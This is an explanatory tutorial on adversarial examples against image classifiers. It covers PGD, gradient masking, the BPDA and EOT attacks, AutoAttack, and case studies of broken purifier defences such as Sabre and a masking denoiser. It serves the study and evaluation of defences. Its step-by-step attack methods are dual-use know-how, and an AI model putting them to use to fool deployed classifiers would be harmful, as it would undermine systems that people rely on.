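# Input purification and sparse-activation defences against adversarial examples: how they work, how to test them, and when they hold up

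## What adversarial examples are and what a defence has to show

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. The input is usually a photograph, and the attacker changes its pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In one demonstration, they took pictures that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly, and altered them until it labelled every one an ostrich.

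A defence is a change to the classifier, or to what comes before it, that should make the system harder to fool in this way. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues put the literature at more than 3,000 papers in 2021, and complained that it was often unclear which defences improve robustness and which only defeat the attacks people usually run. Two families of defence are purifiers, which clean or rebuild the input before the classifier receives it, and sparse networks, which let only some of their internal signals through. A percentage reported for either means little unless the reader knows what the attacker could change and how hard anyone tried to break the defence.

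### Attacks, norms and budgets

Let f be the classifier, x an input and y its true label. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for an input x′ close to x with f(x′) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label t in advance and needs f(x′) = t. Targeted attacks are harder, so a network that withstands every untargeted attack also withstands every targeted one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) notes that this is why papers proposing a defence usually report untargeted results.

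The distance between x′ and x is usually measured by a norm of the difference x′ − x. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest value of that norm the attacker may use. Much of the work on defences uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers, scaled here to run from 0 to 1.

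The l∞ norm (l-infinity) is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255 in this norm lets the attacker change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The l2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. With an l2 budget of 0.5, the attacker could change one value by half its range and leave the rest alone, or change all 3,072 by about 2.3 steps each. Both budgets are standard settings for CIFAR-10 on the RobustBench leaderboard, but a change that uses the full 8/255 on every value has an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. For ImageNet, a set of much larger photographs, the leaderboard uses 4/255 in l∞.

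Researchers try to choose ε small enough that the true label cannot change. With an l∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so no defence can do better than guessing. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the right budget also depends on the data. People can often still read a handwritten digit from the MNIST set after noise of 0.3, whereas 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable. They also concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, since a real attacker may rotate the picture or make some other change that no norm captures. They keep norm budgets because a system that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, although withstanding the small changes does not guarantee withstanding the realistic ones.

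Two percentages describe a defended system. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly with the defence in place. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. An input that the system gets wrong before any attack counts as wrong in both, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Both figures are needed because a classifier can be unaffected by attacks and still be useless. One that labels every CIFAR-10 picture "cat" scores 10% on both, whatever the attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that small networks trained against a strong attack sometimes ended up predicting the same class for every input.

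### Why tiny changes add up

It is not obvious that a change of 3% per pixel value should matter at all. The simplest explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and it needs only a linear classifier, one that multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Call the weights w and the attacker's change η. The score moves from w·x to w·x + w·η. Under an l∞ budget the best the attacker can do is to move every value by the full ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative:

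η = ε · sign(w)

Every product then has the same sign, so nothing cancels. If there are n values and the weights have average size m, the score moves by ε · m · n.

A CIFAR-10 picture has n = 3,072 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.0314, each value contributes only about 0.0003 to the change in score, but the total is 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If a picture's score is less than 0.96 above the threshold, the attacker can push it below. Doubling the picture's height and width, with the same average weight and budget per value, lets the attacker change the score four times as much.

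Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on such a classifier. If each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the contributions cancel. With weights all of size 0.01, the typical net movement is about 0.017, some 55 times less than chosen changes produce. Szegedy and colleagues had found a similar gap in experiments on MNIST digits. When random noise made the digits hardly readable, the classifier still got 51% of them right, but chosen changes about one-sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. Testing a defence with random noise therefore shows very little about how it will perform against attackers.

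Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered by the rule above with ε = 0.25. Deep networks are not linear, but many of their components are nearly linear because that makes them easier to train. So they replaced w with the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the input, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel, and took one step of size ε in the direction of its sign. This is the fast gradient sign method. With ε = 0.25, it made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST test digits, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

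Linearity may not fully explain adversarial examples. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) lists rival accounts, including one that classifiers rely on features of the data that do predict the label but that an attacker can easily disturb.

### Projected gradient descent, one step at a time

One large step is a crude attack on a curved function, since the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and measures the gradient afresh at each. For an l∞ budget the update is

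xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient with respect to the input, α the step size, and Π the operation that brings the result back inside the budget.

Suppose the budget is 8 and the step size is 2 on the 0–255 scale, the setting Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. The attacker starts from a random point inside the budget, runs the current picture through the network and computes the loss, which is high when the network gives the true label a low probability. One backward pass yields the gradient for all 3,072 values. The attacker uses only the sign of each gradient and moves each value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. The projection then moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge. For example, if a value was 120 in the original picture, is now 127 and has a positive gradient, the step takes it to 129. That is 9 away from the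 original, so the projection cuts it back to 128. A value that has gone from 120 to 118 and steps down to 116 is within the budget and stays there. The attacker also keeps every value between 0 and 255, then repeats the process from the new picture.

With an l2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. If the total change to the input is then longer than ε, the projection scales all of it down to length ε.

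Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured that an attacker using only gradients would not do much better. This was too optimistic about PGD as it is commonly run. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced failures to the fixed step size and the usual choice of loss. Some defences also cause gradient masking, which makes the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

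### What a complete claim contains

Results for the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack depend heavily on the details of the test. Every row of this table uses the same dataset, norm (l∞) and budget (8/255).

| Attack | Whose gradients the attacker follows | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| One gradient-sign step | The network's own | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network's own | 50.0% |
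| PGD, 20 steps | The network's own | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy's | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained only on unaltered pictures | 86.0% |

The last row alone could suggest that this network is 86% robust. For others to check a robustness claim, it must include the dataset, the norm, the budget, what the attacker knows, the attack and its settings, and the clean accuracy. For example, this network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 87.3% on clean pictures and 45.8% against l∞ changes of at most 8/255, made by an attacker who knows all the weights and runs 20 steps of PGD with step size 2/255. If any of these details is missing, the result can't be compared with anyone else's. This also applies outside image classification. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems such as robots, warns against comparing attack success rates across different assumptions about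 the attacker.

Defenders are most tempted to limit what they assume the attacker knows. The first rows of the table assume a white-box attacker, who knows the whole defended system, including any purifier and all weights. Carlini and colleagues justify this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public. They allow secrets that the defender can easily replace if they leak and that an attacker cannot work out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, which matters for purifiers that add noise. A fixed random vector added to every output does not qualify, because an attacker can subtract it.

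### Why robust accuracy is only an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right for every change within the budget. Nobody can try every change, and Croce and colleagues note that computing this share exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so researchers use attacks to search for changes that cause errors. If an attack finds one, the input is not robust, but if it fails, we can't tell whether no such change exists or the search was too weak. The accuracy measured under any attack is therefore equal to or higher than true robust accuracy.

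Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. Even after a hundred attacks have failed, one successful attack within the stated budget and norm can refute the claim. If a defence is claimed to withstand l2 changes of up to 1.5, an l∞ attack that needs a larger l2 change may be interesting but does not refute that claim. Once a valid attack succeeds, the originally reported robustness figure is wrong, and later comparisons should use the lower one.

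Even carefully measured robust accuracy tends to fall when a model is tested again with other attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, their fixed set of four attacks, on the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues. They list its reported robust accuracy as 47.04%, and AutoAttack reduced this to 44.04%, a small drop. Across 49 non-random models from published papers, AutoAttack gave a lower figure than reported for 48, and for 13 of them the difference was more than 10 percentage points. The robust accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero.

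Attacks give only an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, but a mathematical proof, called a certificate, can give a lower bound. For an MNIST network by Zhang and colleagues with a reported robust accuracy of 96.38%, AutoAttack lowered the figure to 93.96% and a certificate guaranteed at least 93.32%, so the true value lies between those two. Few defences have bounds this close together, and certified accuracy is often far below the accuracy measured under attack.

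RobustBench's entry rules complicate testing for both families of defence. At its launch, the benchmark accepted only classifiers with mostly non-zero gradients, no randomness, and no optimisation loop during classification, because standard attacks are unreliable on the rest. A purifier that adds random noise breaks the rule against randomness, so its robust accuracy has to be measured with an adaptive attack, one designed for that particular defence.

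### The baseline, and two other ideas

Adversarial training is the defence that the others have to beat or add to. During training, an attack such as PGD first alters each batch of pictures to make the loss as high as possible within the budget, and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those altered pictures. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one problem: choosing weights θ that minimise the average, over the data, of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all permitted changes δ. Taking seven attack steps before each weight update requires roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. The method also lowers clean accuracy; a wide network of the same design reached 95.2% when trained on unaltered pictures. The training attack has to be strong, because with large budgets, networks trained on single gradient-sign steps resisted those steps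 but not PGD. Adversarial training with a strong attack has held up well in later tests. In Croce and Hein's tests, nearly all the most robust models were variants of it, and several defences advertised as better scored below the 2017 original. A purifier in front of an ordinary classifier therefore has to leave more accuracy than adversarial training does under the same budget and an equally strong attack, and one in front of an adversarially trained classifier has to raise that classifier's own figure. The baseline is not high, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still describe robustness to small norm-bounded changes as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

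Input purification uses a model that tries to turn an altered picture back into a natural one before the classifier sees it. One explanation of why adversarial attacks work, given in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), is that they push a picture away from the set of natural pictures. If so, a model that has learned what natural pictures look like might bring the picture back to where the classifier is reliable.

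A layer with sparse activations passes on only some of the values it computes and sets the others to zero. The k-winners-take-all design keeps the k largest. A small change to the input can alter which values are kept, which makes the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues explain that the designers expected these jumps to leave an attacker who follows gradients with no useful direction.

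## How to test a defence against an attacker who knows it

PGD works only if the gradient points towards higher loss. Gradient masking makes the gradient useless to PGD without removing any adversarial examples. Suppose a purifier rounds each pixel value to one decimal place before the classifier receives it. Moving a value from 0.53 to 0.54 changes nothing, because both round to 0.5. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD never leaves its starting point. But a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise 0.53 to 0.561, which rounds to 0.6, so the purifier triples the attacker's change. A tester who ran only PGD would report that this system was almost perfectly robust.

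### How gradients go missing

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three forms of gradient masking that result directly from a defence's design.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. They come from steps without a useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression, and from arithmetic that overflows or loses precision.

Randomness in the defence makes its gradients stochastic. If a purifier adds fresh noise each time it runs, a gradient computed with one noise sample may point the wrong way for the next.

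Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long computations, such as those in a purifier that refines a picture over hundreds of passes through a network. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by some factor at every pass. If that factor is 0.9, less than a billionth of the gradient is left after 200 passes.

A network can also learn to mask its gradients during training, even if it contains no rounding, randomness or loops. This masking is harder to spot because it isn't visible in the code.

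### From the source code to a finished attack

Tramèr and colleagues used known techniques to lower the accuracy of all thirteen published defences they examined, almost all of which had already faced some adaptive attack. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. There is still a sensible order in which to build one.

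The tester first reads the paper and the source code, lists every operation between the pixels and the predicted label, and marks those that round, sort, loop or draw random numbers. Complicated defences often depend on one or two components, and an attack aimed at those can be simpler and stronger. Tramèr and colleagues started as close as possible to plain gradient descent and added complications only when that failed. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences.

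The attack should then cover the whole defended system, including the purifier. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues repeated a test of a defence that compresses pictures as JPEGs. The original test had attacked the network without the compression, then passed the altered pictures through the full system. Accuracy was 74% when they repeated this method, but 1% when their attack included both the compression and a masking layer in the network they used.

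Tramèr and colleagues call an attack's loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. The usual cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the true label's probability, can fail this test. Suppose one altered picture gets probabilities of 0.34 for the true label and 0.33 for each of two others. The classifier is still right, and the loss is 1.08. Another altered picture gets 0.40 for the true label and 0.45 for a wrong one. This attack succeeds, but its loss is only 0.92, so a perfect optimiser would choose the failed attack. The margin, which is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the true one, avoids this problem because it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Extra terms usually make the loss harder to optimise, and Tramèr and colleagues advise leaving them out unless the attack needs them. Sometimes it is easier to aim at a particular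 wrong label. Against defences that try to detect altered inputs, the attacker can pick a real picture from another class and alter the input to match that picture's values at some inner layer of the network.

If the gradient is missing or wrong, the attacker has to replace it. Athalye and colleagues' method for shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Let g be the purifier and f the classifier, so that the system computes f(g(x)). A purifier's output usually looks much like its input, g(x) ≈ x, so the attacker can treat its derivative as that of a function that returns its input unchanged:

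∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = xₜ ≈ ∇_z f(z) at z = g(xₜ)

Each step of the attack then goes as follows:

1. Pass the current picture xₜ through the real purifier to get z = g(xₜ).
2. Pass z through the classifier and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate from the loss to z, and stop there.
4. Treat the result as the gradient at xₜ, take a PGD step and project back into the budget around the original picture.

In the rounding example, the gradient at z = 0.5 may show that a higher value would raise the loss. Three upward steps of 2/255 take the pixel from 0.53 to about 0.554, and the rounded value jumps from 0.5 to 0.6.

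BPDA also works on a layer without usable gradients deep inside a network. The attacker writes a smooth function that resembles the layer and uses it only in the backward pass, keeping the original layer in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both passes, the attack became many times less effective or failed completely. BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than usual.

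For random defences the standard tool is expectation over transformation, or EOT. Write f_r for the system when its random numbers take the value r. The attacker knows how the system draws r but not which value will come up, and so attacks the average:

∇ₓ E_r[f_r(x)] = E_r[∇ₓ f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_rᵢ(x)

At each step, the attacker runs the same image through the system n times with fresh random numbers, computes a gradient each time, and updates the image once using the average. Averaging 100 draws cuts the noise in the gradient to a tenth of that from a single draw, but takes 100 times as much computation. If the purifier is random and also rounds, the attacker applies BPDA within each draw.

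Attacking a purifier that runs an optimisation loop may require a third technique, reparameterisation. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the purifier leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). If the purifier searches for the nearest picture that an image generator can produce, the generator itself can serve as h. The attacker then searches over z for a picture h(z) that is within the budget and that the classifier mislabels. This search uses the gradient of f(h(z)), so the attacker doesn't have to differentiate through the loop.

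Even with a usable gradient, an attack has to run for enough steps. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, depending on the defence. Pintor and colleagues tested a group of networks trained to differ from one another, and its accuracy was 48% against 10 steps of PGD but 0% against 100. A tester can plot the loss and accuracy against the number of steps, try several step sizes and random starting points, and stop only when more steps or starting points no longer change the result.

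The next step is to run attacks that use no gradients, even when the attacker has full access. Some need only the output probabilities, and others only the predicted label. The attacker can also estimate a gradient by raising and lowering each input value slightly and comparing the losses. This takes 6,144 runs of the system per step for a CIFAR-10 picture, so in practice attackers change values in groups. Tramèr and colleagues found that gradient-free attacks sometimes did better than gradient-based ones when the loss was hard to differentiate.

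Last, the tester checks that no value in the altered pictures differs from the original by more than ε or leaves the permitted range. The attacker may change the defence's code while searching for these pictures, but the unmodified defence has to do the final scoring, with fresh random numbers. The stated budget needs checking too. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defence from the previous year's conference whose published plot showed attacks succeeding only about 30% of the time at a budget of 2.5. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so a budget of 1 already lets the attacker swap any picture for any other, and a working attack should have succeeded every time.

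The quality of the attack also matters during training. Many papers combine a new defence with adversarial training and claim that the combination is stronger than either one. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training did not reliably find adversarial examples.

### Warning signs

A failed attack often leaves signs in the results. The easiest one to check is accuracy at a very large budget. With no limit on the change, an attacker can replace an image of a cat with one of a dog, so accuracy has to reach zero, and if it doesn't, the attack is broken. Accuracy should also fall clearly as the budget grows. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, and more, so a nearly flat curve suggests that the attack is not using the increase.

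A weaker attack should not beat a stronger one. If a black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs, finds more errors than a white-box attack, the gradients are probably misleading. If a single large step beats many small ones, the longer attack has probably got stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss. Athalye and colleagues also suggest sampling 100,000 or more random points within the budget. If random sampling finds errors that PGD missed, the PGD search is not working properly.

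If accuracy keeps falling as steps or restarts are added, the attack has not converged, and running it for longer would probably lower accuracy further. On a jagged loss surface, the loss jumps between almost identical inputs, so a gradient is accurate only over a tiny distance. Averaging gradients over many nearby points may then reveal a direction that a single gradient does not.

Athalye and colleagues say that their warning signs may not cover every case of masking. Popovic et al. (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object to relying on them for defences that inject random noise. So finding none of the signs only weakly supports a result, though finding one is a good reason to distrust it.

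### Indicators that a program can compute

Pintor and colleagues turned the common failures into six indicators that software can calculate while an attack runs. The thresholds below are the ones they used in their experiments.

| Indicator | When it fires | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it gives an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | Random moves of at most 0.001 in l2 change the loss by 10% or more on average, over 100 samples | EOT |
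| Silent success | The final picture fails, but an earlier one in the same run succeeded | Keep the best picture found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The picture works against a stand-in model but not against the real system | A loss or stand-in that includes the whole defence |
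| Unconstrained failure | An attack with no budget limit fails | A different loss |

The tester runs the first two checks on a small random sample (ten pictures in the paper's experiments) and repairs the gradients before running the full attack. The tester runs the next three checks after the attack. If none of them finds a problem and the attack still fails, the tester tries an attack with no limit on how much it can change the picture.

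Silent success is a programming error in which an attack returns the last picture it tried, even when an earlier one had already got the wrong label. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most used Python attack libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. Defences tested with that code could therefore look more robust than they were.

To check whether the indicators would have caught real mistakes, Pintor and colleagues applied them to defences whose original tests were known to be wrong. At least one indicator fired for each defence. Repairing the tests lowered robust accuracy from 32% to 0% for a defence that transforms pictures at random, and from 95% to 1% for one that trains a network to give extremely confident outputs. No indicator fired for an ordinary network with 0% robust accuracy or for an adversarially trained one with 48%, which suggests that the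 indicators do not fire for every test.

Pintor and colleagues' results on six other defended models are harder to interpret. The unconstrained attack failed on at least two of the ten sampled pictures for each model, and they call all six evaluations unreliable. These failures show that the attack had a fault on those pictures, but not how many more errors a better attack would find within a budget of 8/255. The true figures could be close to the reported ones. Pintor and colleagues also warn that a stronger attack may exist even when no indicator fires.

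### AutoAttack and the defences RobustBench leaves out

AutoAttack is the usual first test for a new defence. It runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the pictures that have survived so far. The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the cross-entropy loss. The second is the same algorithm with a loss called the difference of logits ratio, where the logits are the raw scores before the network turns them into probabilities:

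(highest wrong score − true score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged, but it can push cross-entropy gradients to zero because the probabilities become almost exactly 0 or 1. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that leads to a chosen wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the model's outputs.

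Croce and Hein fixed all the settings in advance and used them for every dataset, model and norm. They included different kinds of attack because some fail badly on particular classifiers where another works. In Pintor and colleagues' tests on the network with extremely confident outputs, the cross-entropy version of the attack left 99% accuracy and the ratio version left 0%. The ratio version was the weaker one on a defence that rejects suspicious inputs, leaving 68% accuracy compared with 3% for the cross-entropy version.

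RobustBench, which scores its entries with AutoAttack, excludes three kinds of classifier, and Croce and colleagues give a separate reason for each. If a classifier's gradients are mostly zero, for example because it rounds its inputs, a tester has to use weaker gradient-free attacks or design a BPDA substitute by hand, and nobody can standardise that design. If a classifier is random, EOT may not be enough, and the label for the same picture can change from run to run, so robust accuracy means something different. If a classifier contains an optimisation loop, backpropagation is very difficult or takes a huge amount of computation. Croce and colleagues say they will relax these rules if someone finds reliable standard tests. They also acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and help to prove it, so exclusion doesn't mean that a defence fails.

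Even a network that meets the rules can appear more robust than it is. A k-winners-take-all network with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% kept only 18.50% under AutoAttack, and Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts lowered its accuracy to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks.

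Another attack, by Guo and colleagues, outperformed it on 16 of 20 defended models, according to *AUTO-ART*, a review of testing methods (Talluri, 2026). Guo and colleagues had noticed that the gradient of one part of a loss can outweigh the rest and send an attack in a poor direction. The review also mentions incorrect gradients as a reason for inflated results with diffusion purifiers.

### A differentiable denoiser that masks its gradients

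A fully differentiable purifier with no randomness and no loop satisfies all of RobustBench's rules. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built one that stopped gradient attacks almost completely but gave no real protection. They placed a standard denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. With the classifier's weights frozen, they trained the denoiser on adversarial examples for at most one pass through the data, at a learning rate of around one millionth. The denoiser had a skip connection, a path that carries the input straight to the output. Designers normally add such paths to help gradients flow.

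These are the results for a small classifier, ResNet-18, on 500 CIFAR-10 images with an l∞ budget of 8/255. In the last column, the system randomly picks one of three classifiers, each with its own denoiser, for every prediction.

| Attack | Classifier alone | With denoiser | Random choice of three, with denoisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps, 5 restarts | 0% | 88% | 89% |
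| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | – | 75% | 70% (with Square Attack added) |
| Square Attack alone | 1% | 1% | 74% |
| PGD with BPDA | – | 0% | 3% |

The complete AutoAttack would have exposed the problem in the single classifier, because Square Attack cut its accuracy to 1%. Choosing among classifiers at random removed that safeguard. When AutoAttack detects randomness, it prints a warning, which Boytsov and colleagues call easy to miss, and suggests a version for random defences that contains only gradient attacks with EOT. They added Square Attack back, but it did little against the random system, whose outputs changed from one query to the next.

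Boytsov and colleagues used a simple adaptive attack. After its brief training, the denoiser returned nearly the same picture it received, so they computed the gradient as if the denoiser were not there.

The gap was wider when they first gave the classifiers some adversarial training, with a budget of 2/255. The random system then kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack with Square Attack added, compared with 71.1% for the best CIFAR-10 entry they list from RobustBench. A developer who relied on these standard attacks could have claimed a record. But when they crafted adversarial examples against the classifiers alone and passed them through the full system, accuracy fell to 18.2%.

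The system showed several of the warning signs. Accuracy fell slowly as the budget grew and had not reached zero at a budget of 1, where the attacker can replace the whole picture. Gradient-free attacks beat gradient attacks on the single classifier. Randomness alone was not enough to defeat AutoAttack. Against a random choice of three different adversarially trained networks without denoisers, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to between 29% and 47%, slightly below the average when PGD attacked the networks one at a time. The system looked strong because it combined masked gradients with randomness.

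### Sabre, a published purifier with 0% robust accuracy

Diallo and Patras presented the purifier Sabre at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Sabre filters and rebuilds each input before an adversarially trained classifier labels it. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) examined the paper and then the code, and found that the paper's own figures alone showed that Sabre had not been tested correctly.

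One plot showed over 60% accuracy on MNIST at an l∞ budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same grey square, so no defence can beat guessing, which is about 10% accurate here. Diallo and Patras replied that this argument was sound in theory but did not guarantee that any attack would find such changes. They were right, but they were also conceding that the plot showed high accuracy because the attacks were weak.

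On a set of spoken commands, Sabre's accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% after 20 steps of PGD. Sabre's developers explained that it filters more strongly when it detects more noise, so attacked inputs come out cleaner. Carlini replied that leaving the input unchanged would then be a stronger attack than any in the paper. The paper also reported about 30% accuracy for adversarial training on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, where the usual figure is above 90%, which made Sabre's advantage look much larger. The developers attributed the difference to training with 7 steps of PGD instead of 40.

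The Sabre paper described the defence as robust to adaptive attacks, but nobody had designed an attack specifically for it. The paper took "adaptive" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input, and counted AutoAttack as such a test. It also treated gradient-free attacks as outside the scope of its claim. Carlini points out that an attacker who can compute gradients can also use attacks that don't need them.

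Carlini then broke four successive versions of the code, each with a very small change.

| Version | What spoiled the gradient | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | Unnecessary BPDA around the purifier | Remove the BPDA | 0% |
| First repair | A rounding function with its slope reversed | Add BPDA around the rounding | 0%, on a model Carlini trained |
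| Second repair, May 2024 | Rounding to a few fixed levels | Skip the rounding while searching | 0% |
| Third repair, June 2024 | Not established | Reverse the direction of each step | 4% |

In the original release, the purifier was differentiable, but the test code replaced its gradient with the BPDA approximation, which was much less useful to the attacker. Removing that replacement, a one-line change, lowered MNIST accuracy to below 5% at a budget of 0.3, and increasing the attack from 7 steps to 100 lowered it to zero. But against Boytsov and colleagues' denoiser, the true gradient failed and BPDA succeeded. So a tester should try both on a differentiable purifier and report the lower accuracy.

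Diallo and Patras accepted that this attack worked and added a rounding step that the paper had not described. They said that it had always been part of the defence and was too minor to mention. The step used a home-made function meant to round in a differentiable way. Ignoring the scaling for decimal places, its output is

floor(x) − c·x + (0 or 1)

where c is a small constant and the last term decides whether to round up. Between jumps, the slope of this function is −c. PGD looks only at the sign of the gradient, so it makes no difference that c is small, and every step goes the wrong way. Carlini calls it the most extreme form of gradient masking he has seen.

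With BPDA around the rounding, the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 picture. On MNIST it succeeded only 21% of the time, but that resistance came from the rounding. The repaired version rounded every MNIST pixel to fully black or fully white, so a black pixel raised from 0 to 0.3 went back to 0. Earlier work had measured a 13% success rate against this kind of rounding alone, so adding Sabre seems to have weakened the defence. When Carlini rounded to one decimal place instead, the attack succeeded every time on MNIST too.

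The authors said that the CIFAR-10 repair was incomplete, and in late May they released about 300 lines of changes and a trained model. The new code rounded the input inside the denoising network, which made the gradient zero everywhere, and the system appeared to keep 90% accuracy. Carlini turned the rounding off while searching for adversarial examples, turned it back on for scoring, and published the result the same day.

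The June version removed all the rounding. The authors said this code matched their original experiments, although they had earlier insisted that the defence needed rounding. Carlini ran their own test on it and found that PGD raised accuracy to 100%, whereas the paper had reported 93%. He then made PGD step in the opposite direction, which reduced accuracy to 4%. He offered no firm explanation for why the gradients pointed backwards. He sent the resulting adversarial examples to the authors, who, by his account, were unwilling to check them.

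## Cleaning inputs with autoencoders and variational autoencoders

Natural images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images. Choosing all 784 pixel values of an MNIST-sized image at random, for example, would almost never produce a digit. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images lie on or near a surface, called a manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of attacks and defences, gives 10 or 50 dimensions as examples for MNIST.

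A classifier learns only from images on the surface, so its training doesn't control what it does elsewhere. An attacker can move a picture in 784 directions, most of which lead off the surface. As a defence, a model that has learned where the surface is could move the picture back to the nearest natural image, removing most of the attacker's change.

The usual model for this is an autoencoder, which has two networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder turns the code back into a picture. Developers train both on natural images until the output closely matches the input. Because the code is short, the decoder can produce only a limited range of pictures, and training makes them resemble the natural images.

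The argument has gaps. The classifier may make mistakes on the surface itself, and a purifier is not designed to move a picture that is already there. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) notes that adversarial examples produced from scratch by a generative model may defeat this kind of defence, because they contain no added change to remove. The purifier may also return an altered picture to the wrong place on the surface, as a small example shows.

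### Perfect on clean data, wrong under attack

Suppose each input has two values, x1 and x2. Natural inputs all have x2 = 0, so they lie on the first axis. The true label is "positive" when x1 is above zero, and the classifier answers "positive" when x1 + 10·x2 is above zero. It is right on all natural inputs, but its large weight on x2 makes it easy to attack. The purifier returns (x1 − 6·x2, 0).

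| Input | Score without purifier | Purifier's output | Score with purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), unaltered | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, −0.2) | −1, wrong | (2.2, 0) | 2.2 |
| (1, +0.2) | 3 | (−0.2, 0) | −0.2, wrong |

An attacker who knows only the classifier lowers x2 by 0.2. The purifier defeats this attack and moves the input further onto the correct side. Raising x2 by 0.2 does not fool the bare classifier, but it makes the purifier move the input across the decision boundary. A tester who made adversarial examples on the bare classifier and then purified them would miss this second attack and wrongly conclude that the defence works.

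The purifier and the classifier together form a new classifier with the score x1 − 6·x2, and the attacker only has to fool this combined classifier. The purifier helps a little. If the attacker may change both values by up to ε, the bare classifier fails at ε = 1/11, or about 0.09, and the defended one at 1/7, or about 0.14. A purifier that returned (x1, 0) would have raised this threshold to 1.

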